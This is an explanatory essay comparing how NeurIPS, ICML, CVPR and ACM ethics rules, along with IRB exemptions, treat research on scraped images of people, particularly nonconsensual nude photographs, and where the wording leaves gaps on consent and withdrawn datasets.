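# Ethics guidelines at machine-learning and computing venues, and whether reviewers enforce them for sensitive image data

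## Background: peer review, research ethics and images of people

Computing researchers publish most of their important work at conferences, and many large conferences set ethical rules for the papers they publish. The rules cover consent, privacy, the treatment of human participants and foreseeable harm. They apply in addition to the law and any ethics review at the authors' university or company, and a conference can refuse a paper that breaks them. The main machine-learning conferences include NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and CVPR (Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition). Two societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and USENIX, run many of the other computing conferences, including leading ones on computer security. A conference, or any other body that chooses which papers to publish, is called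 a venue. Venues' ethical rules are hard to apply to research on images of real people, especially nude images that researchers have copied from the internet without asking the people shown.

### How a conference decides on a paper

Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, and a few researchers in the same field review and score it. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, usually a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision. Program chairs run the whole process and make the final decisions. NeurIPS 2021 had four program chairs for 9,122 submissions and accepted about a quarter of them (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). Four people cannot read that many papers, so they depend on reviewers and area chairs to notice problems. Some venues therefore let reviewers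 refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers, who advise the chairs but do not make the decision.

Most sciences rely on journals for peer review. Machine learning relies on conferences because they publish full papers, decide within months and carry the prestige that journals carry elsewhere. Hiring and promotion committees count papers at a handful of these conferences, so rejection can hurt an author's career. It does not keep the work from the public, since many authors post their papers on preprint servers before or during review. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) points out that these servers do not exercise the same oversight. Review also happens only after the authors have collected the images and trained the model.

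### Review boards and pictures that are already public

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee at a university or company that is supposed to approve research on human subjects before it starts. *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) describes how the American system grew out of scandal. After the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and other abuses, Congress set up a national commission in 1974. Its Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal agencies then based the Common Rule, the regulation that gives IRBs their powers, on these principles.

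The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), requires a review board to have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. The board can approve a study, demand changes or forbid it. To approve one, it must find that the study minimises risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits, and that the researchers will seek informed consent unless the rule allows a waiver. The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, which leaves out much work at private companies.

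Research on photographs that researchers scrape (copy automatically from web pages) usually avoids board review because of two definitions and an exemption. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information "through intervention or interaction", or whose "identifiable private information" the investigator obtains, uses or studies. Someone who downloads photographs interacts with nobody, so the study could qualify only under the wording about private information. Information is "private" if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect no observation or recording, or if a person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view. A picture on an open web page often fits neither description, in which case the study is not human-subjects research.

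Even if a board decides that the pictures are private and identifiable, the rule still exempts secondary research, meaning research on material gathered for another purpose, if the information is "publicly available". This exemption also applies to material about children.

The rule's exemption for public data does not contain the term "minimal risk", and nobody has to show that the risk is low before relying on it. The rule defines minimal risk as harm no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations, and the term helps to determine which studies can have a quicker review. Critics often say that the rule classes public data as minimal risk, which describes the thinking behind the exemption better than its wording.

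A woman who sent an intimate photograph to a partner could reasonably expect it to stay between them, so it fits the definition of private information fairly well. Once somebody leaks it on an open forum, it is also publicly available, and the exemption can apply. Strangely, on this reading, the leak itself puts the picture outside the board's oversight. A university may be stricter than the rule, but Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* also bases its working definition on access, counting data as public if anyone can reach it without special qualifications, permissions or privileges.

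In practice, boards mostly follow the text. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) reports that boards generally declare work on public online data either exempt or not human-subjects research. Brown and colleagues also suspect that practice varies widely between universities, but they base this on anecdote and know of no systematic study of how boards treat scraping. Consistent with this, *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey of staff at 59 American boards found no consensus on which studies of online data need review. The staff also admitted that they lacked technical expertise.

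The main objection is that the risk depends on what somebody does with the data next, even if the data is already public. Metcalf and Crawford give the example of a study that tried to unmask the street artist Banksy. The researchers took a name that a newspaper had already printed, searched electoral rolls for the man's former addresses and his wife's, and compared these with the locations of the artworks, using a technique developed for tracing serial criminals. They wrote in an ethical note that they respected the man's privacy and so had used only data in the public domain. Each item was public, but combining them exposed a private citizen and his family. Data & Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule*, from a research institute in New York, adds that if the rule excludes public datasets from the start, nobody is required to assess the risk at any stage.

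Photographs make the objection stronger, because a face can be used to identify someone. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million pictures that shaped modern computer vision. It included voyeuristic beach photographs and pictures taken up women's skirts. They easily matched people in such nonconsensual pictures, most of them women, to real identities using commercial reverse image search. Those identified included teachers and professors. People in a dataset may therefore be identifiable even if it contains no names.

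The exemption still has some merit. Social scientists have complained for decades that rules made for medicine obstruct harmless or valuable work. Strictly requiring consent from everyone involved could, for example, rule out field studies of landlords who discriminate by race. Audits of image datasets depend on the same freedom, since the auditors cannot contact everyone in the pictures. The objection to the exemption therefore shows that somebody should assess the risk of research on public images, but not that such research always needs consent. Under the Common Rule, often nobody has to assess that risk. Even when a board reviews a study, the rule says it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as what others may later build with it.

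### Sensitive images and consent

Sensitive image data means images of real people whose exposure can harm them, such as nude photographs, medical images, and surveillance footage of people who seldom know that anyone is keeping it. One person found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion links to pictures with captions, and one of its makers replied that the website hosting the files was responsible. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and audits DataComp CommonPool, a scraped collection of 12.8 billion pictures with captions. It estimates that at least 100 million of these pictures show human faces that the automatic blurring missed. Most of those faces are small and poor in quality, but some are clear and appear beside a full name. The audit also found photographs of children and birth certificates.

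People whose pictures are online often did not agree to have them posted, because the person who uploads a picture may not be the person in it. Even someone who posts a picture of herself has not agreed to its use in research. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) break informed consent into three parts: the person has enough information about the study, understands it, and agrees without pressure. She must also be able to withdraw later. Posting a picture meets none of these conditions for a study she has never heard of. Some dataset makers offer to remove anyone who asks, but Andrews and colleagues object that people who do not know they are in a dataset cannot ask to leave it.

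Some researchers have relied on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a copyright holder's work, to justify using photographs of people. Prabhu and Birhane call this a fallacy. The licence covers copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and does not establish that the person photographed consented.

People's expectations also depend on the setting. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows in a way that suits the context it came from. Someone who shares a picture with an account's followers or a performer's customers has not necessarily offered it to a laboratory. This is consistent with a survey of Twitter users, cited by Pennekamp and colleagues, in which 61.2% did not know that researchers used tweets and 64.9% thought researchers should not use them without permission. People would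 probably be no more comfortable with researchers using photographs of their bodies. Hong and colleagues note that a photograph on an open personal blog is still protected personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so being public does not make it free to use.

Nonconsensual use means collecting, using or sharing a person's image for research without their agreement to that use. Use can be nonconsensual even if the person willingly published the image.

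### Image-based sexual abuse and nudity detection

The multinational survey *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) defines image-based sexual abuse as taking, creating or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them. The term covers posting a former partner's private photographs as well as making a sexual deepfake of a stranger. It has largely replaced "revenge porn", which implies that the offender wants revenge, though many do not, and that the victim provoked the abuse.

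Machine-learning researchers work with nude images when they train software to recognise nudity or sexual content, a task called nudity detection. Platforms use this software to moderate what their users upload, and Akyon and a co-author (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, present better classifiers as a way to keep those users safe. Developers train the software on many pictures labelled as nude or not nude. They then test it on pictures it has not seen, counting how many nude images it misses and how many beach holiday or medical photographs it wrongly blocks. Two groups that want to compare their detectors must run them on the same pictures. Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues, in *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research*, list these needs as training, testing and benchmarking, and note that researchers typically meet them by scraping images or reusing an existing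 dataset.

All of this requires a great many pictures. They need not show people who haven't agreed to be included, but scraping is the cheap way to get them, and people who scrape images seldom know what they have collected. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that NudeNet, a dataset researchers commonly use to build nudity detectors, contained several images of child sexual abuse.

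Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025), in *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, argue that researchers who distribute nude images they collected without consent perpetuate image-based sexual abuse. The argument is strongest for distribution, because sharing an intimate image without consent is part of the definition of such abuse. Researchers share these images when they print them as examples in a paper or put a dataset online for others to download. It is less clear whether a team commits abuse if it scrapes images, trains a detector on its own machines and then deletes them. The team has used the images without consent, and has benefited from a leak if they were leaked, but it has not passed them on. Cintaqia and colleagues object to this too, arguing that scraping is nonconsensual even when the original posting was consensual. An ethics rule about publication will catch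 a printed image more easily than it will catch scraping.

### How venues came to write ethics rules

Security researchers ran into the gap in IRB review early. They scan other people's networks and study stolen passwords, often without dealing directly with anyone. The Menlo Report, published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012, adapted the Belmont principles to this kind of work and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under its guidance, researchers should consider everyone a study might affect through their computers or data, whether or not those people count as human subjects. Pennekamp and colleagues write that internet measurement researchers built their norms around the report. They also cite interviews with 16 researchers who described ethics as a craft they learned from mentors and peers, because review boards lacked the technical knowledge to judge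 their work.

Machine-learning researchers took up ethics later and began with a different concern, the effect of their inventions on society. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement on the work's broader impact, good and bad. The same year it piloted an ethics review under the philosopher Iason Gabriel. In 2021 it introduced ethics guidelines and replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist of questions that authors answer about the ethics and reproducibility of their paper. Bengio and colleagues record that the chairs described ethics review at that stage as "educational, not prohibitive" and said that they did not aim to police submissions.

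NeurIPS then adopted a Code of Ethics, which was in force by 2023. Andrews and colleagues noticed that its provision on institutional review repeats the old gap. Under the provision, authors should follow their institution's procedures when the research involves "direct" interaction with human participants, and scraping involves none. The code covers privacy and consent in datasets separately.

In 2022 the US National Academies urged the whole computing field to build ethical considerations into scientific publishing. Two years later, Cranor and colleagues, writing for the Computing Research Association, found that ethics requirements were still much more common in some subfields than in others. They recommended that conferences require authors to discuss consent even for data that someone else collected, because a person who agrees to one use of their data may not agree to its redistribution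 or to another use.

Anyone who judges a paper against these rules has to ask whether the venue had a relevant rule, whether its wording covers what the authors did, and whether anybody applied it. A venue can have a rule whose wording misses the case. For example, authors who scrape nude photographs from an open forum may truthfully report that their board declared the study exempt, and they may comply with a provision about direct interaction, while nobody in the pictures knows of the study. A reviewer who found no breach of that rule made no mistake. If the same authors print an uncensored photograph at a venue whose rules demand consent, the wording does cover them, and the remaining question is whether any reviewer objected.

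## What NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR ask of authors

ICML adapted its research rules from the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, and CVPR's derive from guidelines that NeurIPS wrote in 2021. The three venues' rules differ most on consent and on how much authors must disclose in the paper.

How strictly a guideline binds authors depends largely on its verb. Authors who skip something they "must" do break a rule, but they may skip something they "should" do if they have a good reason. Authors told to "consider" a risk comply by thinking about it, whatever they then decide. These are the ordinary meanings of the words. None of the three venues defines them, and a program chair could read "should" more strictly.

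### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

NeurIPS publishes the code on a separate page and reprints it in the 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers, where the penalties are heavier. Under the preamble, authors and organisers "must" adopt the practices in the code, but most of the clauses use "should".

The code's clauses on data apply to every dataset used for a submission, "both for publicly available data and internal datasets", so unlike the Common Rule, the code has no exemption for photographs that were already public.

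On privacy, datasets "should minimize the exposure of any personally identifiable information" unless the people concerned gave informed consent. The code doesn't set an acceptable level of exposure or define identifiable information. A clear face ought to count, given how easily Prabhu and Birhane identified people in ImageNet by name, but an author who had removed names and captions could argue that she had complied.

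The consent clause covers any paper that "chooses to create a dataset with real data of real people". Those authors should ask participants for "explicit consent", or say why they were "unable" to ask.

The clause applies only to teams that create a dataset. A team that downloads an existing collection of photographs does not have to give the explanation it requires, but the clauses on privacy, licences and withdrawn datasets still apply.

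Read literally, the clause only requires authors to ask. NeurIPS presumably expects them to respect the answer, but the clause does not cover cases where a person refuses or never replies.

The code does not settle when an author is "unable" to ask the people in the images. An author who studies a century-old archive cannot ask them. An author who scrapes 100,000 photographs from a forum cannot either, but only because she chose a method that never put her in touch with them. If she counts as unable, the exception covers almost all scraping, and the clause only requires a sentence of explanation. Otherwise, the clause rules out most large image datasets, including some that researchers build for audits. Reviewers have to decide whether an explanation is good enough without a standard to judge it by.

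The clause on human participants is firmer. If research involves direct interaction with people, authors "are required to follow existing protocols in their institutions", such as IRB review. This includes people's interaction with a technical system as well as with researchers, so the clause covers chatbot studies, but it doesn't cover scraping, as Andrews and colleagues noted. Authors whose institution has no formal process "can" use an informal equivalent. The code's examples are an internal ethics review or a review by peers, so a lone researcher could apparently comply by consulting colleagues.

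NeurIPS calls a dataset deprecated when its creators have taken it down for any reason. It asks authors to check with the creators that a dataset "is still available for use", and to stop using a withdrawn one except to audit it or assess it critically. Copies of a popular dataset often stay online after the creators remove the original. The guidance covers these copies too, because it restricts use of any dataset the creators have withdrawn. It does not cover a dataset that critics have condemned but its creators still offer. NeurIPS keeps a list of deprecated datasets but presents it only as "some indication", so a dataset missing from the list may still be deprecated.

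NeurIPS says authors should use privacy protocols, encryption and anonymisation to protect data against leaks and theft, with stronger measures for more sensitive data. It introduces this part of its code with "We propose some reflection and actions", which is weaker than its language on consent. The code gives biometric and medical data as examples of sensitive data. It does not mention nude or sexual images, although the same reasoning applies to them.

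The human rights clause contains the code's strongest language. NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity" and "strongly discourage[s]" work that could be used to deny people their rights, including privacy. The clause therefore only discourages a dataset that invades people's privacy lawfully. The code does not specify whose law counts, which is awkward for a conference with authors in many countries. Under a separate clause on legal compliance, authors should ensure "adequate awareness" of regional requirements, which is a weaker aim than the heading suggests.

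Other clauses cover what a finished system might do. Authors should say whether others could use their approach for harassment or abuse. They should check local law before collecting bulk surveillance data, and surveillance should not be used to predict protected characteristics such as race or sexuality.

NeurIPS uses "must" for a few requirements. Authors must pay participants appropriately, pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and respect the licence of any dataset that has one. On paper, the guidelines therefore protect the people who label photographs and the owners of dataset licences more firmly than the people in the photographs. One possible reason is that wages and licences are easy to check, whereas the field has never agreed on consent for internet data.

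### The NeurIPS checklist

Authors apply the code through the checklist, which NeurIPS includes in the template for every 2026 paper. Seven of its sixteen questions concern ethics, data or participants. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers, chairs and ethics reviewers see the answers. "N/A" can mean either "not applicable" or "not available", so a reader must check the justification to know which.

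The questions match the code unevenly:

| Clause of the code | Checklist question that raises it | What "N/A" means for that question |
|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 9: does the research conform to the code "in every respect"? | The authors have not reviewed the code |
| Privacy | 10: does the paper discuss positive and negative impacts? Privacy is one example | The work has no societal impact |
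| Consent | 13: do the authors document new assets? The guidance adds that they should discuss consent | The paper releases no new assets |
| Human participants | 14 and 15: instructions, pay, risks to participants and IRB approval | The paper involves no crowdsourcing or human subjects |
| Withdrawn datasets | None by name; 12, on licences and terms of use, comes closest | The paper uses no existing assets |
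| Secure storage | None by name; 11 covers safeguards for releasing risky data or models | The paper poses no such risks |
| Human rights | None by name; 9 covers it through the code | The authors have not reviewed the code |

The most important gap concerns consent. The code's clause covers authors who create a dataset, while the checklist covers consent only for authors who release one. A team that scrapes photographs and trains a model but doesn't release the photographs can truthfully answer "N/A" to question 13. The code still requires an explanation from that team because it created a dataset of real people, but no checklist question prompts the team to write one. Even for teams that release their data, the guidance is unclear, because consent from "people whose asset is used" could mean consent from the people in the photographs or from the people who own the photographs.

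Similarly, an author who doesn't know that a dataset's creators have withdrawn it can complete the whole checklist without finding out. She might see a notice if she visits the dataset's web page to look up its licence for Question 12.

Question 11 addresses scraped images more directly than anything in the code. According to the guidance, datasets scraped from the internet could pose safety risks, and authors "should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images". This again concerns release, and it leaves "unsafe" undefined, so a filter for violent or illegal pictures might satisfy it even if the remaining photographs show people who never agreed to be in the dataset.

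NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and that "no" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors who answer "no" to question 9 should explain the special circumstances that require them to depart from the code. Those who answer "N/A" are saying that they have not read the code, but even this does not by itself lead to rejection.

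NeurIPS desk rejects papers that omit the checklist, meaning that it refuses them before full review. Its guidance warns that reviewers will view unfavorably a "no" to the questions of whether the abstract matches the results and whether a paper with experiments discloses enough to reproduce them. None of the ethics questions carries that warning.

Reviewers have good reason to go easy on honest answers, because if a "no" led to rejection, authors would learn to write "yes" and reviewers would know less. The handbook likewise tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and harms. But leniency only works if somebody reads the justification and acts on a bad one. Reviewers can partly do this through the overall score. A paper needs "no unaddressed ethical considerations" for either of the two highest scores, and the review form gives unaddressed ones as an example of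 what can earn the lowest. Reviewers still have to judge whether an author who explains why she did not ask for consent has addressed the matter.

### After review at NeurIPS

Any reviewer or area chair can flag a paper for ethics review, and in extreme cases the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says the process is not disciplinary or punitive and reserves rejection for the rare papers that "grossly violated" the code. When this happened in the past, the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

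When a paper is accepted, its authors update the checklist and publish it with the final version. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews and the discussion with the authors. The checklist's most useful effect may be that anyone can compare an answer on consent with what the paper describes, even years later, and see whether a reviewer questioned it.

The handbook also encourages authors to deposit new datasets in a repository that guarantees long-term preservation. This is sensible for most data, but it makes photographs of people harder to withdraw later. Authors who want to keep that option can describe access restrictions instead or justify departing from the advice. The code also applies to NeurIPS's separate track for evaluations and datasets, because that track follows the main track's overall reviewing process and NeurIPS holds its reviewers to the part of the handbook that contains the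 code.

The heaviest penalties come after publication. On its Code of Ethics page, NeurIPS reserves only the right to reject work that violates the code. In the handbook, it adds that it may investigate at any time, including after the conference, and that penalties may include revoking a paper's publication status. Both passages appear under the Code of Ethics' heading on violations, so NeurIPS can probably revoke a paper over its use of data. An author could dispute that penalty, though, because the wording is loose. The sentence on investigations names the Code of Conduct, which deals with matters such as plagiarism and fraud, and one of the penalties refers to "colluding parties", a phrase also used in the rule against authors and reviewers who trade favours.

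### ICML's impact statement and research rules

In its call for papers, ICML 2026 requires authors to include an impact statement discussing the potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects. The statement goes in a separate section that does not count towards the page limit. NeurIPS had a similar requirement but has since dropped it, and ICML still refers authors to an advice post written for NeurIPS 2020.

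ICML lets authors meet the requirement by copying a stock statement verbatim. In it, they declare that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML intends this for the many papers whose effects are already well established for the field. Authors decide for themselves whether their paper qualifies, and the only deterrent to misuse is a warning that the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". The stock wording suits a paper that proves a theorem about optimisation, but it would also fill the required section in a paper on photographs of people, where a reviewer who noticed it should ask why the authors chose it.

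Omitting the impact statement is riskier than including one without substance. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, breaking a requirement in the call for papers may be grounds for desk rejection. Only position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting research, are exempt from including the statement, and ICML expects them to explain their own impact.

ICML's rules on data about people are in *Research Ethics*. Its older *Publication Ethics* page now holds only a notice that newer documents have replaced it. Authors "must follow" the *Research Ethics* guidelines, but the guidelines themselves are less strict than that wording suggests. When the methods, application or data carry direct risks, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify them and to explain their decisions, and strongly encourages them to propose mitigations. Authors don't have to cover speculative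 risks of general-purpose methods, which is fair, but this exemption doesn't apply to risks in the data they collected.

ICML then lists the categories that reviewers use to flag a paper, most with an example of what it expects. For research involving human subjects, authors should provide evidence that they followed their institution's procedures for IRB approval, or that the study "was eligible for an exemption". ICML thus relies on the institution's judgment. If a board exempts a study of scraped photographs because they are public, its authors have the evidence that ICML asks for. If the board decides that the study does not involve human subjects, the example may not apply.

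On privacy, authors who rely on identifiable data should make reasonable efforts to ensure that people "are not identifiable in the research outputs". An author can meet this by blurring the faces in her figures. The privacy example doesn't cover how she got the photographs.

ICML mentions participant consent only in a bracketed list in the heading of one category, "Responsible Research Practice", and never tells authors to obtain it. The reviewer form repeats the category and its list but omits the words "participant consent". ICML also has no clause on withdrawn datasets. It does direct readers to the NeurIPS code "for a fuller discussion" of the categories, so an ICML reviewer could fairly cite the NeurIPS clauses on consent and withdrawn data as guidance. The case that those clauses bind ICML authors is weaker, because referring readers to another body's code for further discussion does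 not normally mean adopting its rules.

The legal category may protect people in photographs more than the ethical ones do, at least when European law covers the authors. Where appropriate, papers should provide evidence that authors followed local law. ICML's examples include the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which can cover even public photographs. ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where it applies. Its list of practices that the Act bans includes AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces.

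ICML's program chairs, like those at NeurIPS, may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. ICML also collects the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask. This provision is in the peer-review rules, which mostly cover offences such as collusion and plagiarism, so ICML probably would not list someone for misusing photographs.

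To promote accountability, ICML now publishes the originally submitted manuscript of every accepted paper, with its supplementary material, alongside the corrected version. Readers can see what changed, but if a reviewer persuades authors to remove an identifiable photograph, it still appears in the published original. The instructions contain no exception for this, so authors need to remove sensitive images before they submit.

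### CVPR's author guidelines

CVPR's 2027 call for papers has no clause on ethics or on data about people, and it refers authors to separate guidelines for further policies. CVPR's ethics rules for 2026 were in its Author Guidelines. The ethics text barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but authors with a paper at the 2027 conference should check that year's guidelines for changes.

CVPR's 2026 guidelines cover data about people in a submission policy and again in a longer list of ethical questions. Under the policy, CVPR expects authors to have collected and used personal data "carefully in accordance with the ethics guidelines". If an IRB approved the use, "stating this is sufficient". Otherwise, authors should describe any pending approval and how they obtained the data. They should also discuss whether and how they obtained consent, or why they could not.

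Read strictly, CVPR's policy requires authors with an exempt study to discuss consent, because an exemption is not an approval. ICML would accept the exemption itself. CVPR may not have intended this, and authors may well write "exempt" and consider that sufficient, but the wording supports a reviewer who wants an answer on consent. Authors whose board approved the study don't have to discuss consent, even if the board waived it.

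CVPR asks much less of authors who reuse a published dataset. It encourages them to check how the dataset's creators collected the data and whether anyone consented, but does "not require them" to do so. Since far more teams use a popular dataset than build one, most authors who work with images of people are not required to check.

In its 2025 guidance, CVPR told authors that they did not have to submit proof of IRB approval, and recommended that those still waiting for a decision hold off on submitting their papers. It also said that new datasets typically require approval in most countries and that getting it is the creators' responsibility. The 2026 guidelines keep the main policy but leave out this advice.

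In 2024 CVPR stated that it had adapted its ethics guidelines from those of 2023, which came from the 2021 NeurIPS guidelines. CVPR 2026 credits CVPR 2025 and the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision for its guidelines, which repeat the 2024 text almost word for word. ECCV, the European Conference on Computer Vision, says its 2026 guidelines came from the same NeurIPS document by way of CVPR. NeurIPS has since replaced the 2021 wording with its Code of Ethics, but the computer vision conferences still use text adapted from it.

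The older wording consists mostly of questions for authors to consider. CVPR tells authors to "consider whether" their data contains identifiable information, whether people consented to its collection, and whether its use could be "degrading or embarrassing for some people". That last phrase is the closest any of the three venues' rules come to describing the harm of a nude photograph. CVPR also asks how authors filter out pornographic images and how people can have themselves removed from a dataset. It calls the list "a prompt for author and reviewer reflection", so an author who reflects and changes nothing has arguably complied.

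CVPR differs most clearly from the present NeurIPS code on consent. It asks authors to say whether they sought "the data owner's permission" before using or sharing the data, and what the result was. If they did not receive consent, they should explain why going ahead "might be appropriate from an ethical standpoint". This is better than the NeurIPS clause in some ways. It covers using and sharing data as well as creating a dataset, it asks authors to report the answer they got, and it asks for an ethical reason for going ahead without consent, whereas NeurIPS accepts that authors were unable to get it.

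CVPR's wording is weak because it refers to the "data owner", who for a photograph is usually the photographer and not the person shown. CVPR's example concerns whether users of a public forum agreed to the use of "the data they produced". For a leaked intimate photograph, that user could be the person who leaked it. NeurIPS refers to the consent of "participants", which at least means the people in the pictures, though the word is odd for people who do not know they are in a dataset. An author who wants to satisfy both venues should report whether she asked the person shown for consent, and treat the owner's permission as a separate question.

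CVPR gives the fullest guidance on withdrawn datasets, and names as examples DukeMTMC-ReID (surveillance footage of pedestrians) and MS-Celeb-1M (a large collection of faces). Papers generally should not use such data, but authors who feel that a fair comparison with earlier methods is impossible without it should justify its use "carefully and in some detail". CVPR is more permissive here than NeurIPS, whose code has no such exception for comparisons. Authors often run old benchmarks because they fear a reviewer will ask for the results, but CVPR makes it a policy violation for a reviewer or area chair to demand a comparison on a withdrawn dataset. In 2025 CVPR still allowed such a demand after detailed consultation with the organisers, but the 2026 edition removed that allowance.

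However, if authors claim a dataset as a contribution, CVPR expects it to be available when they submit the final version. Authors can keep sensitive photographs private and still publish, but they cannot then claim the dataset as a contribution. The 2025 guidance allowed them to put the dataset behind a log-in or a request form, provided they did not unreasonably delay access for other researchers. The rule therefore rewards authors for sharing intimate images, which is the step that is hardest to defend without consent.

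CVPR's stated sanctions are hard to reconcile. CVPR warns that failure to comply with its submission policies, which include the one on personal data, may lead to rejection. In the ethics guidelines, however, the program chairs reserve the right to reject papers with "grave ethical issues" and expect to do so "only in exceptional circumstances". The publicity rule is firmer, since CVPR "will" remove a submitted paper from the conference and proceedings if its authors discuss it with the media before acceptance. CVPR also never publishes its reviews, so outsiders cannot see whether anyone raised an ethical concern about an accepted paper.

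ECCV, whose guidelines belong to the same family as CVPR's, adds more strongly worded rules from its publisher, Springer Nature. Authors who report studies of human participants should state that they obtained informed consent. They must also consider the rights of people shown in images, and will often need written consent before including such an image. Papers that break these rules may be removed from the proceedings. The CVPR guidelines have no comparable rules on the images that authors include in their papers.

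### The three venues compared

| | NeurIPS | ICML | CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Datasets should minimise exposure of identifiable information, unless people consented | Authors should make reasonable efforts to keep people unidentifiable in research outputs | Authors consider whether data is identifiable, degrading or embarrassing |
| Consent | Authors who create a dataset should ask, or explain why they were unable to | Appears only in a category heading; human-subjects research needs evidence of IRB approval or exemption | Authors without IRB approval should discuss consent, or why they could not obtain it |
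| Harm | Authors should communicate known or expected consequences; NeurIPS prohibits work that builds on illegal activity | Authors should discuss risks directly tied to their methods, application or data | Authors should discuss significant potential harms and possible mitigations |
| Withdrawn data | Authors should not use it, except for audit or critical assessment | No clause | Authors generally should not use it and should justify any exception; reviewers may not demand it |
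| Required disclosure | Checklist, published with the paper | Impact statement; stock wording allowed | Statement of IRB approval, or an account of how authors obtained the data and consent |
| Stated sanction | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing; possible rejection for gross violations; possible loss of publication status | Possible desk rejection if the impact statement is missing; rejection on ethical grounds in extreme cases | Possible rejection for breach of policy; rejection for grave ethical issues only in exceptional circumstances |

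## What ACM and USENIX ask of authors

ACM is a membership society that publishes the papers of many conferences. Its code of ethics binds members, its publications policies cover anyone who submits a paper, and each conference adds its own instructions. USENIX relies less on general principles. Its Security Symposium requires every paper to discuss the ethics of its research.

### The ACM code

ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (2018) sets out principles that computing professionals "should" follow, with a few paragraphs of guidance on each. Every ACM member has to commit to ethical conduct. ACM calls the code "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and expects readers to weigh several principles together, so the code seldom settles a case outright. The principles on harm, privacy and confidentiality matter most for images of people.

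ACM defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Its examples include mental injury and the unjustified disclosure of information, and publishing someone's leaked photograph could cause both. Even people who cause harm unintentionally are "obliged to undo or mitigate the harm as much as possible". The creators of an image dataset may be able to do little once others have downloaded it. ACM also asks professionals to analyse the consequences of aggregating data, which was the problem with the Banksy study.

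Under the more specific privacy principle, professionals should use personal information only for legitimate ends, collect as little as they need, decide how long to keep it, and understand "the provenance of the data". Someone who downloads a folder of nude pictures from a forum usually doesn't know where they came from, so she would have trouble meeting that last requirement, even apart from the question of consent. ACM also says that nobody should reuse personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent.

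Unlike the Common Rule, the ACM code has no exemption for information that is already public. If a woman sends an intimate photograph to her partner and he posts it online, the code is most naturally read as still requiring a researcher to get her consent. An author could argue that nobody "gathered" the photograph for a purpose, because the woman sent it herself. This argument seems strained, but the clause does seem written more for companies' customer records than for scraping.

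The confidentiality principle is less useful here because it covers only information that others entrust to a professional, such as client data or research data. It would protect scans that a hospital gives to a laboratory, but not photographs that a researcher scrapes, since nobody entrusted those to her. Professionals may also disclose evidence of lawbreaking to the appropriate authorities, so the principle does not stop a researcher from reporting images of child abuse that she finds in a dataset.

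### ACM's policy on research with human participants

ACM's publications policies apply to everyone who publishes with ACM, including the many who are not members. In its policy on human participants and subjects, ACM (2021) tells all authors to make sure their research practices comply with the code. The policy covers every ACM conference, journal, magazine and book.

It takes its definition of human-subjects research from the US National Institutes of Health. The definition is close to the Common Rule's, so it is just as open to argument about whether a picture on an open web page is private.

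ACM, however, does not repeat the Common Rule's exemption for public data. An exempt study is still research on human subjects under the Common Rule, and the exemption only excuses the researchers from the usual requirements. A study of leaked intimate photographs therefore probably falls under ACM's policy even if a review board has declared it exempt. The researchers "must" then follow ACM's general principles, which include minimising harm, protecting privacy and self-determination, and informed consent. They could argue that the exemption still applies because ACM names the Common Rule among the standards to follow. But ACM also warns that research may be unethical even if local law permits it, and that warning would have little point if a legal exemption settled the matter.

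The policy is weaker for photographs that people posted openly themselves, because if those pictures are not private, the study falls outside the definition and only the code applies.

Authors are responsible for compliance individually and collectively. Where local rules require a review board's approval, authors must get it. Where a country has no such rules, they must at least be able to show that they followed the principles. ACM may demand documentary evidence at any time after submission, including after publication, so authors should keep their board's letter and any consent forms long after the review ends.

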